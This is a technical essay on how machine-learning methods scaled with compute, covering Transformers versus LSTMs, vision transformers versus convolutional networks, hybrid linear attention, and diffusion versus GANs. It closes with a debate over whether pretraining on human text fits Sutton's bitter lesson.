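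The researchers compared three families of models. The first was a modern Transformer. The second was a "retro" Transformer, with four components reverted to early versions: the activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), the normalisation, the position information and the learning-rate schedule. The third was a single-layer LSTM based on a strong recipe from 2017. The Transformers had from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All of them trained on the same collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each family, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and used the results to set the rate for the main runs. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

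| Family | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Their scaling exponents imply that if a Transformer's compute grew tenfold, an LSTM's would have to grow about 24-fold to keep up.

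Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's recipe would give a 352-fold gain. Correcting the recipe, as Hoffmann's group did, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the researchers divide the credit using logarithms. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithm of the total. Together, the switch and the recipe correction, the two changes that depend on scale, account for 88%.

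The 88% is a share of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and that gain is smaller than Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data and other improvements they didn't test may explain some of the gap. Ho's estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for a bias in the historical data could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

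If they are right, the usual way of describing algorithmic progress is misleading. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, and increase the compute without changing the design. Training efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Small developers also gained much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the algorithmic gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from hardware.

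### How far to trust it

The growing advantage at small scale seems fairly well supported, since it was measured on trained models. The factor of 352 is much less certain because it comes from extending the curves to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest runs, whereas the best-tested forecasts of loss extend to perhaps a hundred times. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

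The comparison may also have put the LSTM at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers used one layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried, but a deeper or newer recurrent network might do better at larger sizes. They did not include later variants such as xLSTM. They traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of a sequence. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

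Independent evidence supports the direction of the result. In 2020, Kaplan's group found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, which suggests that the fixed-size memory was the main handicap. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, in which Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. However, they also cite work that found little change in scaling exponents between architectures.

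The comparison probably understates attention's advantage because it uses short sequences and counts FLOPs. An LSTM must finish each step before starting the next, which can leave most of a chip idle. This idle time adds no FLOPs, but the developer still pays for it. The factors of 7.9 and 29 therefore leave out the benefit of parallel training, which was one of the main reasons for designing the Transformer.

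The scaling test wouldn't have changed researchers' choice of the Transformer in 2017, because the Transformer was already better than the LSTM at any practical scale. If the fitted curves are extended backward, the LSTM would be ahead only below roughly 10¹³ FLOPs, which a current graphics card can perform in about a second. The test would still have been useful for predicting that the Transformer's lead would grow.

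### Vision transformers and convolutions

Sutton wrote in 2019 that modern vision networks had kept only a few built-in ideas, including convolution. In October 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published *An Image Is Worth 16×16 Words*, which describes a vision network that largely does without convolution. This network, the vision transformer, cuts a picture into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It has to learn from data most of what convolution builds in.

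Large vision transformers seemed to follow Sutton's pattern on a small scale. They did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on about 300 million. The best one reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and needed about a quarter as much chip time for pretraining.

But that comparison used an older kind of convolutional network. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues took a standard convolutional network from 2015 and modernised it step by step. They first trained it with the methods then used for vision transformers, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% without any change to the network itself. After changes such as larger pattern detectors and different normalisation, it reached about 82%, slightly ahead of a transformer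 of similar size.

It was still unclear whether convolutional networks would fall behind with far more data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by pretraining convolutional networks on about four billion images with a wide range of compute budgets. The loss followed a power law in compute, and their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers with comparable budgets.

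The scaling test would have misled anyone who applied it in 2020 without also updating the older design's training recipe. Part of the apparent difference between the architectures came from how much recent effort had gone into each. When both received similar effort, both passed, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Transformers also have an advantage that an image-classification curve doesn't measure. As Smith and colleagues point out, a developer can use the same components for text and pictures, which is very convenient when building one model for both.

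### Cheaper attention, and the return of recurrence

As developers began to feed models whole books and code repositories, the quadratic cost of attention became a serious problem. Linear attention avoids it by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a product of two separate terms, φ(**q**) · φ(**k**), where φ is some fixed or learned function. The model can then add up the contributions of the keys and values once, instead of comparing every query with every key:

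$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \varphi(\mathbf{k}_t)\,\mathbf{v}_t^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{z}_{t-1} + \varphi(\mathbf{k}_t), \qquad \mathbf{o}_t = \frac{S_t^{\top}\varphi(\mathbf{q}_t)}{\varphi(\mathbf{q}_t)\cdot\mathbf{z}_t}$$

The matrix *S* and the list **z** stay the same size however long the text is, so the work per token is constant, as in a recurrent network. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) states that linear attention with keys and values of length *d* is a recurrent layer with a state of *d*² + *d* numbers. Unlike an LSTM, this layer can train in parallel, because each update only adds to the memory and doesn't depend on the previous output.

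With keys and values of length 128, ordinary attention stores 256 numbers for every token, while *S* holds 16,384 in total. Ordinary attention therefore needs more storage after 64 tokens, and over 15,000 times as much at a million tokens. But the fixed memory brings back the LSTM's problem. The model stores everything it has read in one matrix, so an exact detail from far back, such as a phone number, can be lost.

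In 2022 linear attention looked unpromising because one variant, Performer, had improved much less with size than the plain Transformer in Tay's comparison. Researchers then improved linear attention by changing how its memory updates and using it in only some layers.

The improved update, in a design called Gated DeltaNet, is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t\,\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{v}_t^{\top}$$

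where *I* is the identity matrix. Before storing a new value, the update removes some of what the memory already holds under the same key, so that new information replaces old information instead of piling up on top of it. The number β sets how complete the replacement is. The number α, which is at most 1, makes older content fade, much as the LSTM's forget gate does.

The other improvement was the hybrid, in which most layers use linear attention and a few keep full attention so that the model can still look up exact details. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which presents the Ring-linear models, reports scaling curves fitted by Hoffmann's method. Hybrids had a lower loss than pure softmax attention throughout, and a design with seven linear layers for each full one did well at high compute budgets. Average loss may not reveal worse recall, so *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*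 (2025) examined the two separately while varying the mix of linear and full layers.

### Who uses hybrids, and who went back

In late October 2025, two Chinese companies reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other. MiniMax had built earlier models as hybrids, but it gave its new model, M2, full attention in every layer. Sun, who led the model's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The company's small hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale the hybrids had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining separate pieces of information. The team devised proxy metrics for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the proxies would remain reliable at a larger scale still.

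MiniMax also had practical reasons. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and the software for running it was immature. In theory it needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but Sun wrote that developers still had to solve several engineering problems to get near that point. People online quickly concluded that efficient attention was dead. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that MiniMax had not claimed this. Sun's post supports him, since Sun wrote that the company was still working on the idea and expected its benefits to grow.

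Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, published the opposite result on 30 October. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which refines Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what fades from memory. With the same training recipe, the hybrid beat full attention on every task they evaluated. It also cut the storage for keys and values by up to 75% and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

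Qwen, Alibaba's model team, had already used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, whose 48 layers repeat a pattern of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer, according to NVIDIA. Qwen kept that ratio in its next generation, Qwen3.5. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 full-attention layers among the 60 in the largest version it examined. Moonshot scaled its own design from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, then changed the remaining full-attention layers in K3.1 Pro, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

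| Model | Released | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 36 linear, 12 full |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 62 full |
| Qwen3.5 (largest of three versions) | February 2026 | 45 linear, 15 full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 linear, 24 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 linear, 24 sparse |

In a sparse layer, a small learned component selects which earlier tokens each new token attends to, up to 2,048 in K3.1 Pro. That model therefore has no layer in which every token attends to all the earlier ones. It was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it about three months behind the best public closed models on one long-running index. Linear attention has clearly proved able to scale as part of a mixture. Tay's measurement may well have been right about Performer, but one variant's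 slope was a poor guide to what the whole family could become.

It is harder to say how much of Kimi's success comes from linear attention. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but K3 also changed the connections between layers, the mixture of experts, the training recipe and the data. The *Kimi Linear* comparison isolates the architecture better, though with models about a sixtieth of K3's size. MiniMax's hybrids had also looked fine when they were small, which is a reason to be careful about extending the comparison to larger models.

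MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, though not back to its old hybrid. VentureBeat reported that the company had designed M3, the successor to M2, around a new form of sparse attention.

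## Why did diffusion models keep growing?

Diffusion is a way of training a network rather than a network design like the Transformer. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture, video or text. Around 2022 diffusion overtook generative adversarial networks (GANs) as the standard way to generate images, probably because it is so easy to train. People often credit better scaling instead, and diffusion does scale well, but GANs also scaled once researchers worked out how to keep them stable.

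### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with a picture *x*₀, stored as a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The training program picks a noise level *t*, draws a random number *e* for every number in the picture, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;e$$

ᾱ falls from almost 1 at the first noise level to almost 0 at the last, where the image is unrecognisable. Suppose ᾱ is 0.25, one pixel is 0.8 and its noise is −0.5. The square roots of ᾱ and 1 − ᾱ are 0.5 and 0.866, so the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.5) = −0.033.

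The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and has to predict *e*. Its loss is the squared error:

$$l = \lVert e - e_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

If the model predicts −0.4 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.01. Its noise prediction also gives an estimate of the original pixel. Removing the predicted noise and rescaling gives (−0.033 + 0.866 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.63, while the true value is 0.8.

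The network could try to clean up pure noise in one go. But many different pictures are compatible with a very noisy one, and squared error pushes the network toward their average, which is a blur. The model therefore removes a little of the predicted noise, looks again, and repeats:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,e_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

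Here α is the ratio of ᾱ at this level to ᾱ at the level before, *z* is fresh noise, and σ sets how much of it to add. With the 1,000 levels researchers used in 2020, one step at the example's noise level removes about 1% of the noise, so generating a single picture takes many runs of the network.

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from statistical physics. It showed that the hard problem of modelling a whole distribution becomes regression if a model learns to reverse a slow, fixed process that destroys the data. The experiments were small, using data such as a spiral of points, handwritten digits and tiny photographs.

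Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, got good pictures from the method. They had the network predict the noise and dropped the weights that the theory attached to different noise levels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, dropping the weights improved the FID from 13.5 to 3.2. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A leading GAN scored 3.3 under similar conditions. Dropping the weights slightly worsened the likelihood measure from which they came, so improving the pictures was already a different goal from improving the likelihood.

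### A fixed target and a moving opponent

A GAN consists of a generator network, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator network, which is trained to distinguish these from real ones. Each network's loss depends on the other network, which keeps changing. A diffusion network is trained to predict noise that the training program drew at random, and nothing the network does can change that target.

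A toy example shows why this matters. In regression, a number *u* approaches a target *a* by lowering (*u* − *a*)². With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 20% of the remaining distance. In a contest, one player adjusts *u* to lower the product *uv* while the other adjusts *v* to raise it, and they are in balance when both numbers are 0. If both move at once with the same step size, *u* becomes *u* − 0.1*v* and *v* becomes *v* + 0.1*u*. The players circle the balance point and drift outward, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from it than when they started. Doubling the step size makes the regression converge faster, but it leaves the players about seven times as far from the balance point as when they started.

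Enlarging a network has much the same effect as lengthening the steps. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, note that at the same learning rate a bigger network's outputs often change more with each update. Real GANs are more stable than the toy contest because researchers add penalties that damp the circling. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) even presents a loss that provably converges if training starts close enough to the balance point. But researchers have to find such remedies and check that they still work in larger networks.

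The contest also lets a generator do well by producing only a few kinds of convincing picture, while the diffusion loss averages over every picture in the training set. Recall measures a model's coverage as the share of real pictures that fall within the range of what it generates. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) lists a recall of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, and 0.63 for a diffusion model from OpenAI.

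### How quality changed with compute

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced that diffusion model. They had found earlier that diffusion improved reliably with compute, though its FID on ImageNet was still worse than BigGAN-deep's. Someone applying the scaling test in early 2021 would therefore have chosen diffusion despite its worse score. They closed the gap with a better network and guidance as well as compute. Guidance steers each denoising step toward the requested category, giving up some variety for realism. The guided model reached an FID of 4.59 at 256 × 256 pixels, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep.

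These models used a largely convolutional network called a U-Net. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a vision transformer that works on compressed images, and trained 12 versions for 400,000 steps each. Six appear below, and the number in each name is the patch width. Smaller patches increase the number of tokens, and therefore the compute, but hardly change the number of parameters.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Billions of FLOPs per pass | FID |
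|---|---|---|---|
| S/8 | 33 | 0.36 | 153.6 |
| S/2 | 33 | 6.1 | 68.4 |
| B/4 | 130 | 5.6 | 68.4 |
| B/2 | 130 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| L/2 | 458 | 80.7 | 23.3 |
| XL/2 | 675 | 118.6 | 19.5 |

S/2 and B/4 used about the same compute and got the same FID, although B/4 has four times as many parameters. Extra compute during generation did not make up for a smaller model. L/2 with 1,000 denoising steps did worse than XL/2 with 128, even though L/2 used five times as much compute per picture. After 7 million training steps, XL/2 had an FID of 9.6, or 2.27 with guidance, and was still improving.

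This took little work, which is what matters most for comparing diffusion with GANs. Peebles and Xie used the same training settings at every size, took nearly all of them from Dhariwal and Nichol's model without tuning, and saw none of the sudden jumps in loss that are common when training Transformers.

### Could GANs have grown too?

In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to enlarge a GAN for general use. When they made StyleGAN2, a successful design, 5.7 times larger, its FID got worse, rising from 29.9 to 34.1. Adding attention layers, separate judgements at several resolutions, feedback from pretrained vision networks and other changes brought the FID down to 13.7. They then trained a much larger version for longer, and it reached 9.2.

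The complete system, GigaGAN, has a billion parameters. On a standard test with captions, it had an FID of 9.09, compared with 9.62 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10.39 for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. It generated a picture in 0.13 seconds, while Stable Diffusion took 2.9. But Kang and colleagues say that its pictures were less realistic than DALL·E 2's and followed the prompts less well, so the FID scores overstated its quality relative to DALL·E 2.

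Hyun and colleagues went further and looked for a general way to scale GANs. Training diverged when they enlarged their all-Transformer GAN without changing its settings. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width fixed this. The early layers also contributed almost nothing, so the researchers trained them to match noisier versions of real pictures, much as a diffusion model works from coarse to fine. The largest version scored 2.18 on ImageNet in a single pass, slightly better than XL/2 with 250 guided steps, and both had a recall of 0.57. The best diffusion model in their comparison did better still, at 1.35.

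They found that FID fell roughly as *C*^(−0.456), where *C* is training compute. Fitting the same kind of curve to Peebles and Xie's four models with the smallest patches gives an exponent of about −0.43. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of runs differed in length and other ways and neither curve includes a floor for FID, but it gives no sign that diffusion improves faster with compute than a stable GAN does.

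Stability therefore looks like the better explanation. Researchers could enlarge a diffusion model without redesigning it, whereas GAN researchers had to solve new problems first. Coverage probably mattered as well, particularly for text-to-image models, whose users may ask for anything. Once the large budgets had moved to diffusion, GANs received much less of the work that might have fixed their problems sooner.

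### Images and video since then

Diffusion has lasted in a modified form. Most developers now use flow matching, which mixes a picture with noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction from one to the other. Some models of protein structure use it too. The networks have also grown. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) mentions one with 16.5 billion parameters.

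*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured scaling laws for flow-matching Transformers with up to 2 billion parameters, using 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. Both loss and FID followed power laws with a floor. For a given compute budget, the lowest loss came from about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for text. But the best balance between model size and data depended on the measure. As compute grew, putting more of it into data gave the best FID, while putting more into model size gave the best score for matching the prompt.

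Small forecasting errors matter here too. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) predicted a loss of 0.6414 for an image model with about a billion parameters, and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.2%. But the fitted floor was 0.6183, so the forecast overstated the loss above that floor by nearly half.

### Diffusion for text

Most diffusion language models hide words instead of adding noise to them, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word. During training, a random share of the tokens is masked, and the network learns to fill them in using the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with masks and fills in several tokens at a time. Autoregressive models, the usual alternative, produce one token at a time from left to right.

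Masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, according to an influential estimate by Shen Nie and colleagues. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this estimate in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They first measured a gap of 17.8 times. But the usual score assumes that the model fills in tokens in random order, when in practice it starts with the token it predicts with the highest confidence. Scoring the same models in the order they use in practice reduced the gap to 12.8 times.

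Block diffusion reduced the gap further by writing blocks of text from left to right and using diffusion only within each block. With a more efficient network, the gap was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. Part of this gain comes from making the method more like ordinary autoregression, which is what it would be with blocks of one token.

Scaling alone won't close the gap between masked diffusion and autoregressive models. The fitted exponent was 0.066 for full masked diffusion and 0.062 for the autoregressive model, so diffusion improves slightly faster with compute. If both curves continued unchanged, they would meet at around 10³⁶ FLOPs, while the largest runs in the fit used 10²⁰.

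### When data runs out

The comparison changes when models train repeatedly on the same text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens until they stopped improving. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes over the text, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for about four passes with autoregression and about 100 with diffusion.

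Their explanation is that masking makes the model learn to predict words in many different orders, which works like extra data. When they trained autoregressive models on 16 different orders, the loss came close to diffusion's. They also fitted a formula for the compute at which diffusion takes the lead. This compute grows as the 2.17th power of the number of distinct tokens, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, tens of thousands of times what DeepMind used, though this extrapolates very far from a fit on at most 100 million tokens.

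Much of the advantage may have come from comparison with a weak baseline. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The last row is best read as a draw, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss and Xu and colleagues had tuned the strong setting for the autoregressive model. Adding masking to the training of a well-tuned autoregressive model still helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

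### Where diffusion stands now

Diffusion leads by a small margin in image generation. In Hyun and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, diffusion had an FID of 1.35 (lower is better), compared with 1.55 for the best autoregressive or masking model.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that autoregression is still dominant in text. Diffusion has produced respectable models, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, which performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. But *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several things autoregressive models still do better, including learning from examples in the prompt and reusing stored calculations.

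The main attraction of diffusion for text is speed. According to Wang and colleagues, developers of open-weight diffusion models report about 2.5 times the output of autoregressive models at similar accuracy. Nearly all the large diffusion models now work in blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. For a company that uses much more compute to generate text than to train models, the extra speed could justify a few times as much training compute.

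## Is pretraining a victory for computation or for human data?

Nearly every current language model starts with pretraining, which means training on broad data with a general objective before adapting the model to particular tasks. People often cite pretraining as the bitter lesson's biggest success because it uses so much compute. It also relies on data that is mostly human-written text, so it isn't obvious how much of its success is due to computation.

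### From separate systems to one model

An autoregressive model learns by predicting the next token. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token that might follow, and its loss is

$$l = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, after reading the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss at that position is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training makes "Paris" more likely in this context, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answers.

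A model can't predict the next word well without picking up many skills. To continue "The French word for cheese is", it needs some French. To choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", it has to work out that the subject is "keys", which is part of what a grammatical parser does.

Researchers used to build a separate system for each of these skills. Translation programs combined tables of matching phrases with components for word order and fluency. Many parsers learned from sentences that linguists had diagrammed by hand. Question-answering programs classified the question, searched for documents and picked out a name or date of the right type. By 2017 neural networks had replaced many of these systems, but researchers still usually trained a new network for each task on examples labelled for that task.

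In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder showed that a model could share much of its training between tasks. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrained an LSTM on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and then adapted it to classify texts. In the best case, the adapted model needed only 100 labelled examples to match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, often needed no further training. A user could describe a task in the prompt, add a few examples, and get an answer from the same model that handled every other task. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 71.2% right, while a specialised system that could look up documents got 68.0%. It scored 39.2 for translating French into English, above the best specialised result its makers could find (35.0), but only 32.6 for English into French, where the best specialised result was 45.6. Parsing mostly disappeared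 as a separate step, because a model could answer a question without diagramming the sentence first.

### Whose knowledge does the essay mean?

Pretraining seems to fit Sutton's pattern. Researchers stopped building in grammar and phrase tables, and a general objective with much more compute did better. Anna Rogers, a language-processing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks this account leaves out most of the explanation. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge lose to those relying on computation. Rogers doubts that language models support even the soft reading.

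Rogers points out that Sutton wrote about researchers who build their own understanding of a problem into a system. His argument therefore doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data, which is how a language model gets an enormous amount of its knowledge. Rogers argues that chess and Go are a poor guide to language models because a game-playing program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which situations to learn from, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Text, however, exists only if someone had a reason to write it, and its quality varies with that reason.

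On this view, scaling made models rely more on people, because the training text grew from ULMFiT's 100 million words in 2018 to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. Nobody can read that much text, so researchers also lost control over what knowledge it contained. It almost certainly includes the common patterns of language, but rare ones may be missing without anyone knowing. Rogers likens the current practice of choosing training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks to the older one of writing rules by hand.

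One can reply that collecting text is itself a general method, since the same crawler and the same loss work for French, chemistry and cooking, and the engineers don't have to understand any of them. Sutton's essay gives this reply some support. It lists "learning on huge training sets" among the reasons deep learning won in speech recognition, and its vision example also depended on photographs that people had labelled. If using human data disqualified a method, speech recognition and vision, two of his four examples, would not count.

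But the essay's ending favours Rogers. Sutton asks there for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A pretrained language model contains a lot of what people have discovered.

### Sutton's own answer

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected them to reach the limits of the internet's data and to fall behind systems that learn from their own experience. That would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses to one that scales better with computation.

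Patel objected that pretraining could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that in every earlier case researchers could have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method, but in practice they got locked into the human knowledge. He also thinks pretraining is the wrong kind of start because a model that predicts text has no goal in the world, so it can't find out whether what it said was right. A player who makes a bad move, by contrast, loses the game and can learn from that.

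Sutton was a little less definite in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said "we just have to see" whether another approach will supersede language models. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They got much better by absorbing the internet, but he thinks relying on it will eventually hold them back. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build an alternative, so they have a stake in the answer.

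Whether language models' reliance on human text will hold them back depends partly on how much text is left, whether compute can make up for missing text, and whether models can produce useful data themselves.

### Can compute make up for missing text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, and forecasts that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites annual growth of about 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute.

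To imitate a future with plenty of compute and little text, Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens. With the usual recipe, too many passes over the text made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual setting, fixed this. The loss then fell steadily with size:

$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

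where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the second term is already below 0.04, so an infinitely large model would hardly be better. The researchers got past this floor by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Combining this with larger models gave an estimated limit that the usual recipe would need about five times as much text to match.

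That gain is large but limited. Hoffmann's group found that text should grow at the same rate as model size, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. At that rate, a fivefold saving would postpone a shortage by about two and a half years. Xu and colleagues add that the penalty for having too little text grows with model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula treats it as constant. Larger models therefore gain more from additional text, which fits Rogers's claim that scaling increased the dependence on human data.

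Other kinds of recorded data are more plentiful than text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that video could supply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, roughly 3 to 30 times the estimated stock of text. But a frame of video usually carries less meaning than a paragraph, and researchers still need better ways to train models on it.

### Does human curation survive?

Developers have always selected which parts of the internet to train on. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to keep web pages that resembled text it considered good. It then trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Such filtering is much closer to what Sutton criticised than training on unfiltered text would be, because it depends on researchers' own ideas about what is worth learning.

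*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether such filters last. The study compared 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, with five filtered versions of the same text. The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. At low compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. With enough training, it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped the larger models, perhaps because such documents still show which words occur together.

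This is a good small example of the bitter lesson, but it also supports Rogers, because more human text beat the filters. Its practical importance is less clear. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat using one common filter at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They fitted that forecast to collections of at most 10 billion tokens, so it extrapolates to 24,000 times as much data, much further than researchers have checked such forecasts. They expect filtering to remain important until compute reaches roughly that level.

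### Can models write their own training text?

If models could write useful training text, compute would produce the data and training might no longer depend on people. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". Rogers thinks it can't end the dependence on people, because a model can produce more example summaries, which help another model learn the form, but the facts in them still have to come from people. Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth using, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

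In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on web text, on text that another model had rephrased or invented, and on mixtures. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and invented textbooks alone were clearly worse. But when there was a lot of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone.

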